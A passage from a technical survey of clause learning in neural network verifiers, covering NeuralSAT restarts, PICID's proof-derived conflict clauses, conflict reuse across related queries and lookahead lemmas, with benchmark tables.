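Planet and Reluplex already analysed conflicts in 2017. Planet found conflict clauses by calling an LP solver repeatedly, according to *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025). Duong and colleagues argue that both tools lost much of the benefit of clause learning because they left case splits to the solver's arithmetic component. They add that Marabou, Reluplex's successor, did not learn clauses at the time.

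NeuralSAT is a verifier built around clause learning. Its SAT component chooses phases and applies the learned clauses, while an LP solver and bound propagation check whether a counterexample could still have those phases. If none could, NeuralSAT learns a new clause and goes back to an earlier split.

NeuralSAT also restarts from time to time. It discards all its splits but keeps the clauses, and splits neurons in a different order. Restarts have the same purpose as the several trees in BICCOS, since a conflict that was useless in its own tree can be useful in another.

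Duong and colleagues tested restarts on 60 hard problems for CIFAR-10 networks, with a limit of 30 minutes each. NeuralSAT could restart up to three times, each after 300 branches or 50 seconds. It solved 58 problems with restarts and 38 without. Restarts also reduced the median number of splits by 9%.

Both versions learned clauses, so this result does not measure the effect of clause learning. A new splitting order can help by itself if the first one was bad. Duong and colleagues expect restarting without clauses to bring little benefit, but they did not test this. α,β-CROWN solved all 60 problems. Across all five of their benchmarks, it solved 585 problems and NeuralSAT solved 547.

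The number of patterns a clause excludes can also be misleading. In the largest network, which has 62,464 neurons, the learned clauses contained 16 phases on average. A clause of that length could exclude 2⁶²⁴⁴⁸ patterns, or one in every 65,536. But if the clause only lists the splits of a refuted subproblem, the search had already excluded those patterns when it closed the subproblem.

### Reading the clause off a proof

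BICCOS shortens a conflict by heuristically choosing which splits to drop and recomputing the bound. Isac and colleagues avoid this in PICID, which connects Marabou to the SAT solver CaDiCaL. When an LP has no solution, the LP solver can supply a proof, which consists of multipliers that combine the constraints into a contradiction. PICID includes only the splits used in this proof in the conflict clause.

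Suppose the search makes neuron 1 inactive and neurons 2 and 3 active in the example network. The first two splits already contradict each other, so the proof does not need the split on neuron 3 and the clause leaves it out.

Many of the bounds in a proof follow from other bounds rather than being splits. PICID first tries to reduce the number of these derived bounds that the proof needs, which can shorten the clause further. It then traces each remaining one back until it reaches a split or a constraint of the original problem. It stores the result for each derived bound, so it need not repeat the work when another proof uses the same one.

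Marabou's encoding also shows whether a proof used a split's equation. It gives each ReLU an extra variable equal to its output minus its input. This variable is never negative, and making the neuron active sets its upper bound to 0. If the proof relies on v = z, it includes this bound. A zero multiplier in β-CROWN doesn't show whether the proof used the equation.

The table shows the number of problems solved. The Marabou figures are for a version that writes proofs in the same format as PICID. The parallel version of PICID used 16 cores.

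| Benchmark | Result | Marabou | PICID | PICID, parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Proofs | 82 | 95 | 110 |
| ACAS Xu | Counterexamples | 40 | 42 | 45 |
| MNIST | Proofs | 165 | 209 | 215 |
| MNIST | Counterexamples | 36 | 25 | 54 |

On average, PICID without parallel search was 2.3 to 5 times faster than Marabou at finding proofs, depending on the benchmark. For counterexamples, it ranged from a third slower to 2.9 times faster. PICID also changed the rule for choosing splits, so clause learning does not account for all of the difference. NeuralSAT solved far more of the ACAS Xu problems than PICID, with 135 proofs and 45 counterexamples. Isac and colleagues attribute the gap to NeuralSAT's faster incomplete methods, which PICID does not use because detailed proofs for them are hard to produce.

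A mistake in a refutation is more serious when the refutation is reused, because a false clause can remove a real counterexample from another part of the tree. For each clause, PICID therefore writes a proof that a separate program can check with exact arithmetic. Isac and colleagues report valid proofs in more than 99% of cases. In one case, PICID reported that a specification held although Marabou had found a counterexample. PICID had marked gaps in that proof at the steps where the error could have occurred.

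### Reusing conflicts in related problems

Conflicts can also be useful after the search has ended. Many applications require answering a series of similar queries about one network, for example to find the largest ε for which an image has no counterexample. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026), Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues keep the conflicts from one query and use them in the next.

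Reusing refuted phase combinations is sound if the new problem is a refinement of the old one. Both must concern the same network, the new input region must lie inside the old one, and every output that violates the new specification must also violate the old one. Suppose the new problem had a counterexample with a combination of phases that the old search had refuted. The same input would lie in the old region, produce the same phases and violate the old specification, so the old search could not have refuted that combination.

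Elsaleh and colleagues added the method to Marabou. After the usual bound propagation in each subproblem, CaDiCaL checks the current phases against the inherited clauses. If it finds a contradiction, the verifier discards the subproblem, and if it determines further phases, Marabou adds them as constraints. The method records all the splits on a refuted path as one conflict, without shortening it, and skips a new conflict if a recorded one already covers it. Even a long conflict can be useful in the next problem, because the new search starts from the root.

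They tested three tasks. In the table, a use is either a subproblem discarded or a phase determined by an inherited clause.

| Task | Without reuse | With reuse | Conflicts recorded | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest safe ε, MNIST | 315.6 s | 233.5 s | 107.4 | 8.2 |
| Splitting the input region, spacecraft docking | 84.1 s | 43.9 s | 7.9 | 1.7 |
| Pixels that determine a traffic sign's class | 848.5 pixels | 844.2 pixels | 92.1 | 2.3 |

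The first task uses binary search on ε, and a query can reuse conflicts only from queries with a larger ε. Once the verifier proves that some ε is safe, all later queries use larger values, so they can't reuse the conflicts from that proof. The reusable conflicts come from searches that found a counterexample or ran out of time. Reuse made this task 1.35 times faster on average and raised the number of images completed from 160 to 185 out of 1,000.

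In the second task, the verifier halves the input region whenever a search times out, and both halves inherit all the conflicts. The problems concern a function that certifies the safety of a neural network controlling a spacecraft. With reuse, the verifier was 1.92 times faster on average and solved all 491 problems, compared with 489 without it. The average excludes 189 problems that needed no halving, but including them would barely change the ratio because the first search was limited to five seconds.

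The third task looks for a small set of pixels whose values alone guarantee the network's answer. Reuse reduced the final set by an average of only about four pixels on 70 of the 1,000 images. The average excludes the other images because they produced no conflicts that a later query could reuse. The method was sometimes slightly behind the version without reuse for the first 20 seconds, while it was recording conflicts, but then found smaller sets sooner.

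### Lemmas learned by looking ahead

The search yields a conflict only after it has refuted a subproblem. Davis and Wu (2026), in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, look for such facts before the search starts. Their method fixes each unstable neuron as active and then as inactive, and runs a quick bound computation each time. If one phase is impossible, the neuron must have the other phase everywhere. If fixing one neuron's phase determines another's, the method records the implication.

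In the example network, one such implication is that neuron 1 must be active whenever neuron 2 is. Neuron 3 is active whether neuron 2 is active or inactive, so a SAT solver can conclude that neuron 3 is always active.

The two tests on a neuron can also improve bounds without keeping a split. With refreshed intervals, z₃ lies in [0.1, 0.6] in both of neuron 2's cases. Every input belongs to one of these cases, so the interval also holds before any split. An LP that enforces it proves that y is at least 0.1 in the original problem.

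These lemmas can also shorten conflicts. If a conflict requires neurons 1 and 2 to be active, the verifier can drop neuron 1, because neuron 1 must be active whenever neuron 2 is. When the recorded implications are not enough, Davis and Wu rebuild the conflict one phase at a time, starting with the phases that tightened the bounds most. They stop as soon as a quick bound computation refutes the phases added so far, and those phases form the shorter conflict. When the search has established new phases for the whole problem, the method tests the remaining unstable neurons again.

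They added the method to Marabou with PICID's clauses and to α,β-CROWN with BICCOS's cuts. The table shows the number of problems solved.

| Verifier | Benchmark | Proofs without lemmas | Proofs with lemmas | Counterexamples without lemmas | Counterexamples with lemmas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou | ACAS Xu | 99 | 124 | 24 | 24 |
| Marabou | MNIST | 102 | 137 | 27 | 29 |
| Marabou | SafeNLP | 242 | 266 | 596 | 575 |
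| α,β-CROWN | CIFAR CNN-A-Adv | 91 | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| α,β-CROWN | CIFAR CNN-A-Mix | 88 | 90 | 94 | 94 |
| α,β-CROWN | CIFAR CNN-B-Adv | 95 | 97 | 70 | 70 |
| α,β-CROWN | TinyImageNet | 131 | 135 | 43 | 43 |

Marabou gained much more than α,β-CROWN, which proved only one to four more problems per benchmark. On SafeNLP, a set of language-processing networks, the lemmas helped Marabou prove 24 more problems, but it found 21 fewer counterexamples, so its total rose only from 838 to 841. Davis and Wu explain that the lemmas change the order of the search, so it can take longer to find a counterexample. α,β-CROWN avoided this problem because an attack found all its counterexamples before the search began.

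Testing the neurons took 19.2% of Marabou's total running time on MNIST and at most 2.6% on its other benchmarks. It took between 0.2% and 6% of α,β-CROWN's running time. On TinyImageNet, α,β-CROWN proved four more problems, but the average number of branches rose from 1,684 to 1,763.

The experiments did not switch off each part of the method separately, but the counts suggest that much of Marabou's gain came from the tighter bounds. On MNIST, shortening conflicts was active on only 16 problems, while the combined bounds were active on 160 and produced an average of 1,022 improvements on each. The SAT check discarded a subproblem in about 1% of its attempts in Marabou and 2% to 7% in α,β-CROWN. The check takes much less time than computing a bound, so it may be worthwhile even at this low success rate.
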